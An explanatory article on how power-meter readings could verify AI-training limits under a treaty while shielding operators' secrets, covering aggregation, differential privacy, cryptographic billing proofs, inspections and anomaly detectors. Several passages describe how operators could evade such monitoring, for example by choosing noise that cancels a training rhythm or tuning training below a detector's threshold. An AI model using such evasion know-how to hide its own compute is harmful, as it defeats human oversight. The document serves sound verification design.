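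That proposal suits the monthly bills they studied better than it would suit load curves. A customer who uses half of a group's power may also dominate the shape of its load curve, however many small customers use the other half. A data centre with one big training run is an extreme case. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the main job accounted for 90% of the AI work's peak power, six times the share the 15/15 rule allows.

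### Square-root growth and linear growth

Whether a sum hides its parts depends on whether they fluctuate together. Suppose $N$ loads each fluctuate by a typical amount $\sigma$ (the standard deviation), and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$. The typical fluctuation of the sum is then

$$\sigma_{\text{sum}} = \sigma\sqrt{N\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}.$$

The sum of independent loads ($\rho = 0$) fluctuates by $\sigma\sqrt{N}$, because rises in some loads cancel falls in others, while the sum of loads that move in perfect step ($\rho = 1$) fluctuates by $\sigma N$. If 10,000 accelerators each swing by 300 watts, their total fluctuates by 30 kilowatts if they are independent and 3 megawatts if they move together. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the 30 kilowatts to about 300.

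Household loads are correlated too, since people cook at similar times and switch on heaters in the same cold weather. This shared pattern survives in the sum, which is why utilities can forecast from it, but it reveals little about any particular family. The independent part of a family's load, which distinguishes it from its neighbours, is lost in the total. In a synchronised training run, however, the verifier wants to find the shared pattern.

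Even for homes, protection grows slowly as more are added together. One home's pattern stays the same size while the fluctuations of the others grow with the square root of their number, so it takes about four times as many homes to make the pattern half as prominent. If those fluctuations behaved like random noise, an attacker with an advantage of 0.5 among 23 homes should have 0.26 among 92 and 0.16 among 258. Buescher and colleagues measured only 0.2 and 0.1, so their attack may not be the best possible one, and large groups may be less safe than the table suggests.

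The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how small a training run must be to get lost at a busy site. Assume that every chip swings by 300 watts, that the training chips swing in step, and that the rest serve chatbot users in separate groups of $g$ chips. Each group fluctuates as a unit, independently of the others. At a site with $N$ chips, a run on $n$ of them causes swings as large as all the inference put together when

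$$n = \sqrt{g\,(N-n)}.$$

| Chips per inference group | Training chips needed at a 10,000-chip site | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 8 | 279 | 2.8% |
| 72 | 813 | 8.1% |

Larger sites hide a smaller share. With groups of eight, the run at a 100,000-chip site would need only 0.9% of the chips.

These figures are not detection limits, and a detector could probably do better because the fluctuations from inference are spread over many rates. Kimpson and colleagues tested several strategies, including mixing a training run with other work, and lowering the run's share of the load to as little as 20% did not defeat their detector. They simulated inference as a single unit, though they note that many independent copies would fluctuate less. Shares below 20% remain untested, as do sites where the other work consists of large training runs.

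### Summing over racks

Masking could prevent much of the privacy loss from metering inside racks that have their own storage. If every rack's meter masked its readings, the verifier would receive only the site's total, measured before the storage could smooth it. That total would still show a large synchronised run, but not the load curves of individual racks.

No published study appears to have tried this, and it would be more demanding than household metering. The 100-megawatt site in the earlier example had about 770 racks, and the detector needs two readings a second. At the speed Defend and Kursawe measured, a household meter would take about 1.5 seconds to mask one reading in a group that large. A faster processor would solve this, since Kursawe and colleagues' test program on a computer calculated a meter's masks for a group of 100 in under a millisecond. The meters' clocks would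 also have to agree closely. If half of them ran half a second late, a one-second rhythm would largely cancel out of the sum.

If one meter stopped reporting, the reading for the whole site would be unusable, so an operator could deny the verifier that reading by unplugging a meter. The verifier would notice, and dividing the racks into ten groups would confine the loss to one group's reading. Ghost meters would threaten an operator less than they threaten households, because the operator can count the meters in its own building.

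The verifier could also compare the racks' total with the reading at the site's grid connection, much as utilities check for theft. A gap would suggest that the site has computers no rack meter covers. Cooling and conversion losses would make the comparison imprecise, so a small hidden load could go undetected.

### Summing over sites and companies

An operator with several sites might offer only their combined load curve. Suppose it has ten sites with 10,000 chips each, and one is secretly training on all its chips while the others serve users with chips working in groups of 72. The training site's power swings by 3 megawatts, while the other nine together fluctuate by about 0.76 megawatts, so the training run would still stand out. Matching its swing would take the combined fluctuations of about 140 sites serving users.

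The verifier would therefore know that one of the ten sites was training, but not which one. As more sites are added to the sum, the verifier loses the ability to identify the site responsible long before it loses the ability to detect a run. This may be tolerable if one company owns all the sites, because the verifier at least knows whom to question. If several companies own them, all of those companies would come under suspicion.

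A combined power reading would be even less useful under an agreement that permits some training. A single declared run in the group would add a rhythm to the sum every day, which could mask an undeclared run. The verifier would have to separate several rhythms and match each to a declaration without knowing which site produced which rhythm.

Adding loads together would also hide less about companies than it does about households. If only two companies are in the total, each can subtract its own load to find the other's. In a larger group, all the other members would have to pool their data to work out one company's load, but there are few large AI operators, and one site can easily use more power than the rest combined. Illinois regulators faced a similar problem with power plants and replaced the 15/15 rule with one that allows groups of four, in which one plant may account for up to 80%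 of the total. If one AI company accounted for 80% of a combined load curve, the curve would hide little of that company's activity.

A verifier could start with the summed load of many sites and ask for sums over fewer sites only after an alarm. Halving the group at each step would identify one site among 16 in four rounds. But the verifier could also subtract each smaller sum from the larger one, so the search would expose compliant operators too, and after a false alarm it would expose them without finding a violation.

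Outside information can sometimes reveal the source without any narrower readings. Asghar and colleagues give the example of household load curves published without names alongside a list of power cuts. Anyone can match a gap in a curve to the neighbourhood that lost power. Similarly, if a rhythm in a combined curve stopped at the moment one data centre lost power, the verifier, or any competitor with access to the curve, could infer that the rhythm probably came from that data centre.

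## Can random noise guarantee secrecy and still permit verification?

A sum of many homes' loads hides one home only from observers who know little about the others. Differential privacy, which computer scientists proposed in 2006, largely removes that condition. Whoever publishes a figure adds random noise to it, which limits what anyone can learn about a protected item, whatever else they know. An agreement on AI could use the same method to protect an operator's secrets, but whether verification remains possible depends on the choice of protected item. A short proof shows that if the guarantee covers the presence of a training run, no verifier can reliably detect one.

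### What the guarantee promises

Two data sets are neighbours if they differ in one protected item, such as one household's readings. Acs and Castelluccia (2012), in *DREAM*, call a randomised procedure $A$ ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D_1$ and $D_2$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P(A(D_1)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D_2)\in S).$$

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 1, changing one household's data can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. At ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.11.

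Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a family was at home or away. After seeing the output, the observer's best guess is right with probability at most $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$. This bound is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 88% for ε = 2.

The limit applies to every output and every pair of neighbouring datasets, whereas the leakage rate used for batteries is an average that one exposed night may barely change. The limit holds even if the observer knows the readings of all the other homes, as long as different households' data are statistically independent. That condition fails if, for example, two flats share a heating system, because one flat's readings then reveal something about the other.

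### Noise for a single reading

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, the most that one protected item can change the published figure. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides:

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,e^{-|z|/\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose 1,000 homes together draw 500 kilowatts, and none can draw more than 10. One home can change the total by at most 10 kilowatts, so for ε = 1 the noise scale $\lambda$ is also 10 kilowatts. The published total is wrong by 10 kilowatts on average, or 2%, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 kilowatts.

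To see why this satisfies the definition, let the true total be $f_1$ with a particular home and $f_2$ without it. The probability densities of publishing the value $y$ in the two cases have the ratio

$$e^{(|y-f_2|-|y-f_1|)/\lambda} \le e^{|f_1-f_2|/\lambda} \le e^{10/10} = e.$$

The amount of noise doesn't depend on how many homes are in the group, so large groups lose little accuracy and small ones lose almost all of it. For 16 homes that average 1 kilowatt each, the same 10 kilowatts of noise would be added to a total of only 16 kilowatts. This would keep someone from finding one home's load by subtracting one total from another, but it would also make both totals useless.

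The 10-kilowatt cap has to come from outside the data, such as from the size of the main fuse. If a utility set the cap at the largest reading it had received, one faulty meter reporting 1,000 kilowatts would multiply the noise by 100.

### Noise for a whole day

A utility wants a load curve, which is a series of readings, and each reading reveals a little more about a household. In differential privacy, the ε values of the readings add up, so 48 half-hourly readings with ε = 1 each give ε = 48 for the day. That allows a result to be up to $7\times10^{20}$ times as likely with one family's data as without it, so the guarantee gives no meaningful protection.

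Keeping ε = 1 for the whole day limits each reading to ε = 1/48. This raises the noise scale to 480 kilowatts, almost as large as the 500-kilowatt total. Bringing the average error back to 2% would require 48,000 homes.

Two refinements help somewhat. If no home can use more than 60 kilowatt-hours a day, one home can change the 48 readings by a total of at most 120 kilowatts, so a noise scale of 120 kilowatts is enough. The utility can also smooth the noisy curve, because no calculation on the published figures can weaken the privacy guarantee.

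A slightly weaker definition adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality, which roughly means that the guarantee may fail with probability δ. It permits noise from a normal distribution, which grows with the square root of the number of readings instead of the number itself. For ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = 5.3\,c\sqrt{n}$$

is enough, where $c$ is the most that the protected item can change one reading and $n$ is the number of readings. For the 1,000 homes with the original cap, this comes to 367 kilowatts instead of the Laplace method's 679. The advantage is modest for 48 readings but enormous for the hundreds of thousands that a treaty power meter might take in a day.

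Westrich recommends differential privacy for the statistics that Californian utilities share with outsiders, and says that ε of 1 or less adds under 1% noise to hourly totals for a feeder, the line that supplies a district. With a cap of 10 kilowatts per home, that would hold for a single hour if the feeder carried more than a megawatt, the load of about 830 average American homes. Giving a home the same protection for all 24 hours would take 24 times as much Laplace noise. Westrich's design includes a ledger of the ε the utility has used, but the ledger can only show when the privacy budget has run out. Jelasity and Birman, in *Distributional Differential Privacy for Large-Scale Smart Metering*, considered it an open question whether restricting utilities to differentially private queries was practical.

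### Dividing the noise among the meters

If the utility adds the noise, it has already seen the exact total. If every home adds enough noise to protect itself, the total becomes much less accurate. The combined error grows only with the square root of the number of homes, $N$, because independent errors partly cancel, but for 1,000 homes its standard deviation is still about 450 kilowatts. Acs and Castelluccia overstate the combined error as $N$ times the error from one home's noise.

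Their solution uses the fact that a Laplace random number can be split into any number of independent parts. Each of $N$ meters draws two numbers from a gamma distribution with shape $1/N$ and scale $\lambda$, and adds their difference to its reading. The $N$ differences add up to a single Laplace random number with scale $\lambda$.

Each meter's share of the noise is usually too small to hide its reading. With 1,000 meters and a scale of 10 kilowatts for the total noise, the share is smaller than a watt about 98% of the time. Each meter therefore also masks its reading with random numbers that cancel in the sum, so the utility can recover only the noisy total.

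Acs and Castelluccia tested the scheme on simulated load curves for 3,000 households, with ε = 1 for each ten-minute reading. In groups of 100 homes, the average error was 13% when they formed the groups at random and 7% when they grouped homes with similar consumption.

Over longer periods, protection varied by appliance. Averaged over households, the ε for a full day's use was 0.5 for a television and 1.0 for a kettle, but 7 for a tumble dryer. At an ε of 7, an observer who started with even odds could become 99.9% certain that someone had used the dryer. It was harder to tell when an appliance was used. An attacker who knew a television's signature and had a noisy record of only that television's power use misjudged when it came on by an average of 2.5 hours, compared with 5.4 hours for random guessing. Acs and Castelluccia concluded that it may be difficult to hide whether anyone is active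 at home, but easier to hide what they are doing.

Both the utility and the meters can cheat. If the utility exaggerates the size of a group, each meter adds too small a share of the noise. Fixing group sizes or publishing a certificate for every member prevents this. Dishonest meters can leave out their shares, so the others have to add extra noise in advance. Adding enough to make up for half the meters raises the average error by 50% if all the meters turn out to be honest.

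### Making the noise with a battery

Giaconi and colleagues point out that adding noise to the reported data makes individual bills inaccurate and does not protect customers from a utility that installs its own sensor on the street. A treaty power meter is that kind of sensor, so noise that the operator adds to its own reports would not keep its power use secret.

One way to keep bills usable is to add the noise to the payment. In *Differentially Private Billing with Rebates*, Danezis, Kohlweiss and Rial (2011) calculated how much money customers would have to add to their bills to hide their activities, and designed a cryptographic system for rebating the extra money.

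A battery can instead add noise to the actual power draw by charging or discharging by a random amount, which keeps the bill correct. *Differentially Private Smart Metering with Battery Recharging* (Backes and Meiser, 2012) proposes a way to recharge the battery during use without losing the differential privacy guarantee. *Achieving differential privacy of data disclosure in the smart grid* (Zhao, Jung and colleagues, 2014) also addresses how to control a battery for this purpose.

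However, Laplace noise can be arbitrarily large, so a battery with limited power can't always produce it. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2015) argue in *Toward Practical Differential Privacy in Smart Grid with Capacity-Limited Rechargeable Batteries* that no earlier battery scheme they knew of achieved differential privacy in practice. They say that Backes and Meiser showed only that the battery's limits may matter little in some cases, and that the proof by Zhao and colleagues was incomplete.

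Suppose a home's demand varies between 0 and 10 kilowatts, and its battery can charge or discharge at up to 8. A reading of 1 kilowatt rules out a demand of 10, because the battery could have lowered that only to 2. No finite ε allows a reading that is possible at one level of demand and impossible at another. So the controller has to keep every reading between 2 and 8 kilowatts, the range that every level of demand can produce.

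Zhang and colleagues reshaped the noise so that readings always stay within this range, and proved that the result is differentially private if power is the battery's only limit. But a home that uses half a kilowatt on average can't keep drawing 2 kilowatts or more, because its battery will fill up. Once they took capacity into account, they could prove only a relaxed version of differential privacy.

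No later design can fully avoid this problem, because a battery can't produce the same meter readings for two histories of demand whose energy use differs by more than twice its capacity. No finite ε can then cover both histories, so a household battery can't protect the overnight charging of a large electric car in this way.

More recent work has focused on cost. *Battery-aided privacy preservation of household electricity load profiles under time-of-use tariffs* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a differentially private battery scheme that responds to electricity prices and learns to keep costs down.

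### The most a verifier could detect

Now suppose that an agreement makes a load curve with training and one without it neighbours. Let $S$ be the set of readings that set off the verifier's alarm. The definition then says directly that

$$P(\text{alarm with training}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{alarm without training}).$$

The left-hand side is the detection rate, and the probability on the right is the false-alarm rate. At ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the verifier can detect at most 2.7% of training runs. Better software can't raise this limit, because the inequality holds for any set of readings $S$.

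Applying the definition to the readings that don't set off the alarm gives a second limit, which is lower than the first at higher values of ε. The table shows the lower of the two limits for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

Catching 95% of runs with a 1% false-alarm rate requires $e^{\varepsilon}$ to be at least 95, so ε must be at least 4.55. A lower false-alarm rate requires a higher ε. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a day-long test that raised a false alarm on three of 2,000 days. Catching 95% of runs at that false-alarm rate requires an ε of at least 6.4. These values are necessary but not sufficient, since a meter with a high ε could still produce useless readings.

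The inequality that keeps a burglar's test for an empty house close to chance does the same to the verifier's test for training.

The strength of the protection depends on how much data a single ε covers. If each five-minute record has its own ε of 1, ten records have a combined ε of 10, and the proof no longer rules out reliable detection. A training run lasting weeks would therefore lose the protection that an event confined to one record would keep. This accumulation makes day-long protection difficult for households, but it could help a verifier.

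### Protecting small jobs

An agreement could instead hide whether any single small job ran. It could, for example, define two load curves as neighbours if they differ by one job of at most 6 kilowatts. Training a language model adds about that much to the power draw of an idle server with eight H100 chips.

A larger run then counts as many small changes. If one server's job has ε = 1, a run on $k$ servers has at most ε = $k$. According to the table, the verifier could detect at most 7.4% of runs on two servers and 55% of runs on four. With five or more servers, the guarantee no longer rules out a detection rate of 95%.

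The smallest run that the MIRI draft treaty would monitor takes two such servers about a week, so a guarantee covering the whole week would make that run nearly undetectable. A site meter would probably miss it even without the guarantee, but the choice of protected size still has to take the treaty's limits into account.

The verifier may still be able to find a large run, depending on the noise. At the earlier 100-megawatt site, power falls by 30 megawatts once a second. If the meter takes four readings a second, the main once-a-second swing in the readings rises and falls by about 15 megawatts around the average. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed examines 16 seconds at a time, or 64 readings, which reduces the effect of independent noise by a factor of 5.7. The table uses normally distributed noise with ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million.

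| Protected job | Noise in one reading | Noise left after 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| one server, for five minutes | 1.1 MW | 0.2 MW |
| one server, for a day | 19 MW | 3.3 MW |
| one server, for 30 days | 102 MW | 18 MW |
| eight servers, for a day | 150 MW | 26 MW |

The rhythm should stand out clearly in the first two cases. In the other two, the noise is stronger than the rhythm, though a verifier could partly compensate by combining more than 16 seconds of readings. With one server protected for a day, the site's average power that day would be accurate to about 32 kilowatts, so the noise would barely affect a check on total energy.

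These calculations suggest that noise that protects small jobs can still permit verification, but a customer who rents a hundred servers gets almost no protection. The calculations assume a large run with a steady cadence, and no published study appears to have tested a noisy meter of this kind.

### Protecting timing

An operator might care more about the training cadence, which could reveal something about the model's design. Adding noise to the readings is a poor way to hide the cadence, because two equally strong rhythms at different rates differ more from each other than either does from a flat line. Enough noise to make the two rhythms hard to tell apart would therefore also make training hard to tell from steady work.

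A job's starting time is no easier to hide. If a 10-megawatt job starts ten minutes later, 2,400 readings each change by 10 megawatts. By the same formula, hiding the delay would require adding about 2,600 megawatts of noise to every reading, 26 times what the site draws.

Adding the noise to the detector's final score, which measures the rhythm's strength but not its rate, would weaken detection much less. Suppose that changing the cadence alters the score by at most 0.1. Laplace noise with a scale of 0.1 then gives ε = 1 between any two cadences. In the earlier example, steady training scored 1.6 and the alarm threshold was about 0.91. The noise would push that score below the threshold about once in 2,000 five-minute records.

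This works only if the verifier receives the score and not the readings. Privacy loss also accumulates across scores, as it does across any other releases, so if a run kept the same cadence for a day, its 288 scores could together reveal something about the run. The agreement could reduce that risk by limiting how many scores are released.

### Writing the secret into the agreement

Choosing neighbours is a political decision as well as a mathematical one. Pufferfish, a generalisation of differential privacy, makes the choice explicit. Its users list the facts to protect, the pairs of possibilities an observer must not be able to tell apart, and their assumptions about how the data arise.

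A treaty's list of protected pairs could include "this server was busy or idle" and "the cadence was 0.9 or 1.1 hertz", and leave out "the site was training or not training". Negotiators could then check that no protected pair or short chain of pairs leads from a compliant site to a violation. Chains matter because, in the server example, four protected steps at ε = 1 are enough to keep detection at 55% or less.

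The assumptions behind a privacy guarantee need to be chosen as carefully as the secrets it protects. Households may be roughly independent of each other, but a data centre's scheduler and synchronised training runs make the activity of its servers correlated. Removing one server's job from the records while leaving everything else unchanged may therefore describe a situation that could never occur. If the verifier learns that a synchronised run used the whole site, it also learns what each server was doing, however strong the guarantee for a single server.

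Some secrets are part of what the treaty is meant to verify. If an operator has only one customer who trains models, a correct alarm reveals that this customer was training. Noise can hide other details, but noise that hid this one would also prevent verification.

### Noise that neither side controls

An operator that generates the random noise could subtract the power fluctuations of a secret training run from the noise before adding it to the readings. The fluctuations would cancel, and the verifier would receive exactly what an honest operator with a steady load would have sent.

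If the verifier generates the noise, it can keep a copy and subtract it later. Dividing the noise into shares, as household meters do, works less well with only two parties, because each can subtract its own share, leaving only the other's. Each party could instead add enough noise to provide secrecy by itself, but the operator could still choose its noise to cancel the rhythm in the power readings.

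The two sides could instead generate each random number together.

1. Each picks a secret number between 0 and 1 and gives the other a cryptographic commitment to it. The commitment works like a sealed envelope, since it hides the number but prevents anyone from changing it later.
2. Each sends its number privately to the meter, which checks it against the commitment.
3. The meter adds the two numbers and drops any whole part, which leaves a number $u$ between 0 and 1.
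4. It converts $u$ into Laplace noise. If $u$ is below one half, the noise is $\lambda\ln(2u)$. Otherwise it is $-\lambda\ln(2(1-u))$.

If the operator picks 0.62 and the verifier picks 0.71, the sum is 1.33, so $u$ is 0.33. With a scale of 10 kilowatts, the noise is $10\ln(0.66)$, or about −4.2 kilowatts. As long as one side picks at random and keeps its number secret, $u$ is random whatever the other side does.

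An operator who knew the noise in advance could arrange its load to cancel part of the rhythm, or train when the noise was most helpful. The verifier must therefore keep its numbers secret until the meter has taken the reading, while the operator must keep its own numbers secret from the verifier permanently.

Cryptographers had already designed protocols that produce such noise even when some participants cheat. Acs and Castelluccia considered them impractical for household meters because they require communication between participants and a lot of computation. Two well-funded parties with computers on site could meet both requirements.

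The protocol doesn't prove that the meter follows it. Both sides could test the meter by connecting a known load, revealing their numbers afterwards and recalculating the output. They would still have to trust that the meter behaves the same way in normal use, because it holds the exact reading before adding the noise.

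## Can inspectors get an answer without seeing the readings?

Noise protects readings by making them less accurate. Cryptography can instead leave exact readings with the party they describe and release only the result of an agreed calculation. Researchers developed this idea for electricity bills. Jawurek and colleagues point out that adding many homes' readings together doesn't help with billing, because a bill must be attributable to one customer. An inspector's verdict likewise has to apply to one site.

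### A bill without the readings

*Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) describes a scheme in which customers calculate their own bills and prove to the utility that the bills are correct.

1. The meter takes a reading and seals it in a commitment, the digital version of an envelope. It numbers and signs the commitment, then gives the customer the reading and a random number that opens the envelope.
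2. At the end of the billing period, the customer's computer applies the tariff and sends the utility the total, along with the signed commitments.
3. The utility checks the signatures, makes sure that no commitment is missing from the sequence, and checks the total against the commitments.

The last check works because people can do arithmetic on commitments without opening them. A commitment to the reading $x$ with the random number $r$ is

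$$C = g^x h^r,$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public and the arithmetic wraps around at a very large number. Multiplying two commitments adds the readings inside them, and raising a commitment to the power $p$ multiplies its reading by $p$.

Suppose electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour at night and 30 during the day, and the meter takes one reading at night, one during the day and another the next night.

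| Reading | Price | Cost | Random number | Random number × price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kWh | 10 | 20 | 7 | 70 |
| 5 kWh | 30 | 150 | 4 | 120 |
| 1 kWh | 10 | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| Total | | 180 | | 280 |

The customer sends the two totals, 180 and 280. The utility knows the prices and has the three commitments, so it can check that

$$C_1^{10}\,C_2^{30}\,C_3^{10} = g^{180}h^{280}.$$

To pay only 150 cents, a customer would need to find a false second total that satisfied the equation, and nobody knows a practical way to do that when the numbers have hundreds of digits. The utility learns that the bill is 180 cents but not what the readings were, because readings of 5, 4 and 1 would have produced the same bill.

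This version works only if the utility knows which price applies to each reading. Some tariffs charge more per unit as consumption rises. In an example from Rial and Danezis, the first three units cost 2 each, the next four cost 5 and any others cost 8, so nine units cost 42. Naming the price band would reveal roughly how much the customer used. The customer therefore supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The utility signs every price band in advance, and the customer proves that the hidden reading falls in one of the signed bands and that the hidden price follows from it.

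### What private billing costs and whom it trusts

Rial and Danezis timed both versions on one core of a server processor. The table gives the results for 1,000 half-hourly readings, or about three weeks, at the stronger of their two security settings.

| Tariff | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| price depends only on the time | 0.004 seconds | 0.035 seconds | 250 kilobytes |
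| price depends on the amount used | 41 seconds | 89 seconds | about 10.6 megabytes |

With the simpler tariff, one processor core could check three weeks of bills for all 27 million British homes in about 12 days. The meter also has little work to do. OWASP's *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014), slides from a software-security organisation, describes fitting the meter's computations onto 8-bit microcontrollers, which are among the simplest processors on sale.

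The utility still has to trust the meter. A proof shows that the customer did the right calculation on the signed readings, so it can't reveal a tampered meter or a cable that bypasses the meter.

Customers have to trust the meter too, and the utility usually supplies it. A utility that secretly chose the starting point of the meter's random number generator could work out every random number and uncover the reading hidden in each commitment. Rial and Danezis offer a fix that requires more proofs. The meter signs the plain readings and gives them only to the customer, who makes the commitments with their own random numbers. That version would suit a treaty power meter, since an operator has good reason to suspect a device that the verifier owns.

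Even with perfect cryptography, the result of a badly chosen calculation can reveal the readings. Suppose the utility charged 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for the first reading, 100 for the second and 10,000 for the third. If the bill were 10,502 cents, anyone could tell that the readings were 2, 5 and 1. Both sides therefore have to examine the calculation before they agree to it.

### From a bill to a verdict

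In a treaty version of this scheme, the meter would give its signed readings to the operator, and the verifier would receive only commitments. The operator would then run the agreed test and prove the result, either "consistent" or "not consistent" with the declared work.

Testing five minutes of site readings for a training rhythm that drifts in frequency takes little computation. The test builds a map of 36 time frames by 23 frequencies, or 828 values, and looks for the best path through it. Each value starts as a pair of weighted sums of the readings, using publicly known weights. These sums are the same kind of calculation as a bill with fixed prices, so they need no zero-knowledge proof.

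The later steps do need one, because they involve squaring, taking logarithms, finding medians and comparing paths. To show that a record passed, the operator would only have to prove that no path scores above the threshold, without repeating the whole search inside the proof. That takes about 2,400 comparisons, and the other steps bring the total to roughly 5,600.

If each step took as much computation as one reading under the complicated tariff, the server core that Rial and Danezis used would need about four minutes to make the proof and eight to check it. One such core for the operator and two for the verifier could then keep up with a continuous series of five-minute records. These rough times are probably overestimates, because each reading under that tariff required several proofs at once and processors have improved since 2010. At four readings a second, the meter would have to make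 7,200 times as many commitments as a half-hourly household meter, so it would need a better processor.

No published study appears to have built a private version of this test. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier receives the readings.

Proving a claim about power readings takes much less computing than proving one about the AI computation itself. Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's output took about 500,000 times as much computing as producing the output. The existing methods also didn't hide the model's design.

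Another option is a computer that both sides have inspected. Baker and colleagues describe "trusted clusters", where the verifier supplies and runs the hardware while the operator controls what information leaves the room. For this test, a small computer next to the meter could be enough. Both sides would have to trust it, whereas a proof can come from any computer because the verifier checks it.

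An inspected computer could also run tests that the operator hasn't seen. Baker and colleagues note that publishing a test lets everyone check it for flaws but helps a cheating operator find ways around it, and suggest keeping some details confidential. The operator could limit a secret test to a single yes-or-no output but still wouldn't know what question that output answered, and a series of such answers could reveal as much as the trick tariff.

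### How much can a yes or no reveal?

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but one answer for every five-minute record could reveal up to 288 bits a day. A verifier who could choose each question after seeing the last answer would need only five questions to find the training cadence among 23 possible rates, by asking each time whether the strongest rhythm is in one half of the remaining rates. Ten questions with different thresholds would reveal a record's score to within a thousandth of its possible range.

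An agreement would therefore need to fix the test, the threshold and the number of answers. One answer a day might be enough. Kimpson and colleagues' method for combining a day's records raised a false alarm on three of 2,000 simulated days, and the operator could run it before releasing anything. At that false-alarm rate, a compliant site's answers would almost always be the same, so they would carry an average of only 0.016 bits of information a day.

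### Disputed alarms and missing evidence

An alarm may come from a hidden training run, an overnight batch of inference that happens to have a steady rhythm, or chance. In his November 2026 study of a single H200, Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

The billing scheme already offers a first step for such an investigation. If the utility questions a reading, the customer can agree to open the commitment to that reading and leave the others sealed. An operator could likewise reveal the readings for the five minutes that caused an alarm. It couldn't substitute harmless readings, because the verifier would already hold the commitments.

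If that didn't settle the matter, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly intrusive steps. The verifier could ask for clarification, inspect the suspicious site more closely, run tests that release more information, and let more people examine the operator's declarations. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some of its computers until the investigation is over.

Past test results are much less useful than the readings themselves. If researchers discover a way to disguise workloads that the agreed test has missed for a year, the verifier can't run a better test on a list of "consistent" answers, and it can't recover the readings from the commitments. The agreement would have to require the operator to keep the readings, and it would have to treat any missing readings as a violation.

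Storing 20 four-byte readings a second would be easy, at about 2.5 gigabytes a year, but old readings remain sensitive. Jawurek and colleagues list long retention among the threats to households, because readings may surface in later legal proceedings or show signs of illness. A verifier would want to keep readings for much the same reason, to learn later what nobody noticed at the time. One compromise would be to encrypt the archive so that opening it requires keys from both sides.

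### Reading the logs on site

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read the meter's logs on site, under the operator's supervision. This needs no new cryptography, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects civilian nuclear sites this way.

This keeps the raw evidence available, so inspectors can follow up on something no one thought to write into a test. But the inspectors see the readings, and supervision can stop them from copying files but not from remembering what they saw. An inspector couldn't memorise the 1.7 million readings a meter might take in a day, but could easily remember the average load, the dates of the largest runs and perhaps the cadence, which are the facts a competitor would most like to know. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually act as auditors, because their memory can be wiped afterwards.

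Visits also delay detection. If inspectors came once a month, a week-long run could finish long before they saw any sign of it.

Inspectors could combine the two approaches by running the agreed test on site, on a computer that both sides had checked, and opening the raw logs only if the test raised an alarm.

### Testing for departures from declared work

A test for a rhythm checks whether the power readings look like training. A verifier could instead check whether they look like the work the operator declared. Scher and Thiergart expected it to be difficult to identify work from power use, but suggested it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code. Inspectors could record the permitted work during that access and later look for anything that didn't match.

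Kimpson's experiment with a library of permitted work was, as far as he could find, the first to test this with measurements from outside the chip. He recorded 23.4 hours of current on the H200, which ran a model with only 168 million parameters. The software divided the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 numbers for each, none of which depended on the overall size of the current.

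The detector was an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees that split the data at random. An unusual window takes fewer splits to separate from the rest, so it gets a higher score. Kimpson built the trees from recordings of declared work and set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in a second set of such recordings would exceed it. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

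He tried five disguises:

- alternating between training and inference
- running both on the chip at once
- varying the timing of the training steps
- padding the training
- lowering the chip's power limit

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows under every disguise. The 188 hidden episodes it caught in the continuous test lasted between five seconds and four minutes, and all used the first disguise. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detected after checking that the detector usually raised no alarm between episodes.

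The single false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. No alarms occurred during the 28 minutes of inference, but such a short test can't rule out a true rate as high as 6.3 an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour at a site with 10,000 chips.

The gap between permitted and hidden work was also narrow. The threshold was 0.629, and the best-disguised run never scored below 0.658. An operator who adjusted the training to evade this detector might be able to get a score below the threshold.

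A conventional classifier has to learn from examples of AI training, and it can misclassify permitted work that wasn't in its examples. Kimpson rebuilt one from an earlier study, which had included disguised training among the examples to make the classifier harder to fool. It labelled as training every window in which the declared model was reading prompts. His own detector avoids that error if the recordings include prompt reading, but its alarms show only that the work is undeclared. Its alarm was on 99.8% of the time when the chip ran ordinary non-AI calculations. That would be correct under an agreement that requires operators to declare all work, but a constant nuisance under one that doesn't.

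### Why the recording must be complete and honest

The detector depends on two sets of recordings, one for building the trees and another for setting the threshold. If both sets leave out the idle chip, the detector raises constant alarms, and a verifier would soon notice the mistake. Kimpson also left the idle chip out of the first set while keeping it in the second. Because the trees were built without idle recordings, the idle windows in the second set got high scores, which raised the threshold to 0.786. The detector then missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

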